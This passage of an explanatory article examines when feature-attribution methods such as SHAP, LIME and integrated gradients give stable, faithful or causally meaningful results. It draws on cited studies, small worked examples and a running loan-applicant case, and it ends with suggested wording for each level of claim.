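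However, the model's median R² in repeated cross-validation was −0.314, which is worse than always predicting the average (R² = 0). Li and colleagues rightly treat the ranking only as a source of hypotheses. A bootstrap sample leaves out only about ten of the 28 results, so a chance pattern in the full data appears in most samples. Shuffling the outcomes and rerunning the bootstrap would show how often two features reach 90% when no feature is related to the outcomes.

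### When a weak model still ranks features correctly

A model that predicts poorly can still give a useful feature ranking. *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues, 2024) compares making a model worse by removing cases with making it worse by removing features.

The experiments used three generated datasets of 10,000 cases with 20 independent features, whose coefficients rose in the ratio 1 to 20, so the correct ranking was known. They also used six real medical datasets with 198 to 1,569 cases. Each ranking came from importance scores averaged over random forests trained on 100 bootstrap samples. The experiments repeatedly halved the number of cases, or removed features, starting with the most important, and compared each new ranking with the one from the full data.

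On the generated data, removing features changed the rankings much less than removing cases. With fewer cases, agreement fell slowly while the AUC stayed above roughly 0.8, and rapidly below that. With fewer features, agreement stayed about as high even at an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7. In one dataset, a forest trained on only 10 cases had an AUC of 0.68 and could hardly separate neighbouring features. A forest trained on all the cases but only 10 features still separated them clearly, despite a lower AUC of 0.62.

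If all the features vary equally, the ten with the smallest coefficients account for only 13% (385/2,870) of the variance in the sum that decides the class, so predictions from them are bound to be poor. But the missing features are independent of these ten, so they act like extra noise, which averages out over 10,000 cases.

Dropping features preserved the ranking better in three of the real datasets, and dropping cases did so in the other three. Only two of the differences were significant, and they were in opposite directions. After Lee and colleagues removed correlated features, 16 of 20 comparisons shifted in favour of dropping features. This fits the running example, in which B received most of A's credit when the lender left out A. Nobody knows the correct ranking for the real datasets, so those comparisons measure how closely a ranking agrees with the one from the full data, not whether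 it is correct.

Lee and colleagues suggest removing cases in steps to find out whether a weak model's data lack features or cases. If accuracy barely changes at first, the data probably lack features. A model trained on 28 results is unlikely to stay as accurate when the first cases are removed.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, as Gan and colleagues found, or a useful one. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares two models that screen for opioid misuse. The more accurate model (86.7% against 83.6%) missed 61.5% of the people with a history of misuse, so its importance scores would mostly describe how to recognise people without that history.

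### From signal to the model

The expected squared error of an attribution has two parts:

E[(estimate − target)²] = variance + bias².

Resampling estimates the variance of an attribution. An explainer that ranks columns by their position in the table has no variance, but its output has nothing to do with the model. The same failure can be harder to notice in real software, as when Hwang and colleagues used 100 cluster centres as reference data.

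Exact calculation removes this kind of error, but it doesn't show that the target was the right one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A model has two yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. We want to explain the output of 1 for the case (1, 1).

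Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, whatever the value of x₂. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, so x₁ is relevant here and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. The average is 1 when x₁ = 1 and 1.25 when x₂ = 1.

| Order | Movement from x₁ | Movement from x₂ |
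|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0.25 |

The attribution assigns all the credit to the irrelevant feature and none to the relevant one. Every rerun gives the same ranking because there is no sampling error.

Splitting the average into its four foils reveals where the zero comes from.

| Foil | Difference in output | Attribution for x₁ | Attribution for x₂ |
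|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The feature x₁ matters against two of the foils, but in opposite directions, so averaging over the foils hides both effects. Specifying (0, 1) as the foil correctly gives x₁ all the credit. Specifying a foil doesn't always help, though, since x₂ still ranks first against (0, 0).

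The same thing can happen when the output is also yes or no. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give a function of four features in which the irrelevant feature has a Shapley value of 0.17 and the three relevant ones have −0.12 each. They prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up.

A proof that these problems exist is little evidence of how common they are. For the mildest one, an irrelevant feature with a nonzero value, the proof guarantees the problem in only about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions of four features, and the guaranteed share shrinks as features are added. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds loose, so the true share may be far higher. Even the true share could differ from the share among trained models, because training does not pick functions at random from all possible ones.

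### The reply about the value function

A defender of SHAP can answer that x₂ is irrelevant only under a definition that SHAP doesn't use. When x₁ = 0, changing x₂ moves the output by 2 points, so somebody who doesn't know x₁ learns a good deal from x₂. With v(S) as an average output, the Shapley values divide the 0.25 difference between the overall average and the actual output among the features, as intended. On this view, the mistake is to read the values as a list of the features needed for the prediction.

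The critics agree with part of this, because they blame the choice of v(S) and keep Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues set v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores (2024)* proposes several other value functions that correct some or all of the problems.

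The replacement, however, ignores how far the output moves once the movement exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, a linear score is determined only when all of its features are fixed, so A, B, C and D in the running example would get 0.25 each, although the guarantee counts for twice as much as any other feature. The replacement is also hard to compute. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that this difficulty probably affects any score that is zero for irrelevant features and no others, even for some models whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to calculate.

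Létoffé and colleagues also compared the rankings from both kinds of score on 11 datasets. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.0 on images of digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that the two are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the smallest datasets. A low overlap can't show which score is wrong when the two measure different things.

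### What an attribution cannot settle about small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive attribution can completely fail to show that raising the feature will raise the score, although many people assume it does. The result holds for a large class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Methods in this class are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average reference output. They are also linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

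One feature is enough to see the idea. Let the foil have x = 0 and the applicant x = 1, and consider two models:

- The first rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and keeps rising.
- The second rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls, passing 1 at x = 1.

Completeness forces an attribution of 1 in both. Raising x a little helps the applicant under the first model and hurts under the second.

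The theorem generalises this. It assumes that some reference values lie outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the set of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, which is true for neural networks of reasonable size. Then for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. A test based on the attribution alone therefore can't guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and missed effects than guessing. Repeating the attribution doesn't help, because the proof already uses exact attributions.

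That statement concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they report that the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the curves. This fails for n = 2 if all the reference values lie between 0 and 1, because the share is then at most 15%.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, picked 20 test cases per network, and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test of predicting whether the output would rise or whether it would change at all. Gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

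Three routes remain open:

- In a linear model, the attributions do recover the model's behaviour.
- For a small enough change, the gradient gives the right answer.
- For larger changes, the analyst can query the model directly.

If the output can't change faster than L times the feature, n random queries within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features.

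None of this is evidence against the statement that income and savings account for 1.00 of the gap between two applicants, because that statement is about the whole distance from the foil to the applicant, not a small step from the applicant's own values.

### Instability that belongs to the models

An unstable attribution does not necessarily mean that the explainer is faulty, either. Suppose one refit gives income 0.60 and savings 0.40, and another gives income 0.40 and savings 0.60. Both models are linear, so both attributions are exact. The attributions differ because the models differ, even though both fit the loans well. The Attribution Impossibility theorem starts from this kind of disagreement between models.

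| | Faithful to its model | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | C, the length of the credit record | A ranking by column position |
| Unstable | Income and savings across refits | LIME with too few artificial points |

An analyst can tell the two unstable cases apart by checking each refitted model separately. If switching income from the foil's value to the applicant's changes each model's score by the amount attributed to income for that model, the explainer is working and the attributions vary because the models differ.

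That variation can be worth reporting. *The impact of feature combinations on machine learning models* compares the 100 best and 100 worst models for predicting deaths in hospital, each built on a different set of features. Age accounted for 10% to 17% of the importance whichever features accompanied it. The importance of the concentration of oxygen given to patients ranged from 6% to 25%, and that of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, from 6% to 23%. A wide range doesn't mean the scores are wrong for any one model.

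### From the model to the world

An attribution can be stable and faithful to the model, yet still wrong about borrowers. Suppose the lender records the length of credit records with random errors that vary as much as the true lengths. The true coefficient is 0.5, but estimates of the coefficient for recorded length center on 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.02. The model adds 0.25 per recorded unit, so the attribution describes it correctly. Every bootstrap sample contains the same kind of error, and ten times as many loans would only narrow the interval around 0.25.

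Other biases survive in the same way. Refused applicants have no repayment history, for example, and no resample can supply one.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The explainer repeats itself | Reruns with new random samples and a fixed model, case and foil |
| Refitting gives the same result | Refits on redrawn data and with new seeds |
| This model relies on this feature | Changes to the model's inputs, tests with known answers, randomised-model checks |
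| The feature matters in the world | An experiment, or a causal model whose assumptions someone can defend |

The claims grow stronger down the table, but the third doesn't depend on the second. The model in use may rely on income even if most refits would rely on savings.

The most direct way to test the third claim is to change an input and see whether the output changes. In the two-feature example, setting x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1, so x₂ wasn't necessary for the prediction, despite its Shapley value of 0.25. Changing one feature at a time can miss a feature that matters only in combination with others, so analysts should also change features in groups and check that the altered cases could occur. Researchers applied the same logic to language models by inserting cue words into text that contained no reasoning.

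Lee and colleagues knew the rule that generated the outcomes, so they could check whether a ranking recovered it. Knowing the rule isn't enough to test whether the ranking is faithful to a trained model, because the model may instead rely on features correlated with those in the rule. Testing faithfulness requires a model whose workings are known, such as one written by hand.

A randomised-model check runs the same analysis on a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* takes its name from a 2009 study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to human emotions, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests. The 2025 paper similarly reports that a simple classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights could partly predict whether film reviews were positive. It also cites 2018 work by Adebayo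 and others, in which image attributions still looked plausible after the model's weights were randomised.

To turn this into a test, the analyst chooses a score that matches the claim, such as the share of credit that goes to emotional words. If k of B random models score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

(k + 1) / (B + 1).

Twenty random models are enough to give a p-value just below 0.05. The ranking by column position fails any such check because it never changes. Exact Shapley values change with the model and can pass even when they rank an irrelevant feature first, so passing is necessary but not sufficient.

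*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns that several incompatible explanations can fit one fixed model equally well, in which case researchers should report all of them. The Llama circuits for the date task are a likely example.

Changing the model's inputs is not enough to support the fourth claim. Editing the recorded length of a borrower's credit history changes the score but not whether the borrower repays. The lender could claim that guarantees improve repayment if it had assigned them at random and compared repayment with and without them.

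### Wording for each claim

For the lender's applicant, an auditor could accept the following statements.

| Claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| The explainer repeats itself | "For this model, applicant and foil the calculation is exact, so rerunning it returns the same values." |
| Refitting gives the same result | "In models refitted to bootstrap samples of the same 1,000 loans, income and savings together contributed about 1.00 (standard error 0.03). Savings ranked above income in 16% of these models, so their order is not established." |
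| This model relies on this feature | "In the model in use, replacing the applicant's income with the foil's, and changing nothing else, lowers the score by 0.60." |
| The feature matters in the world | "Among past borrowers, income and savings together are associated with the outcome. We have not tested whether raising either one would change it." |
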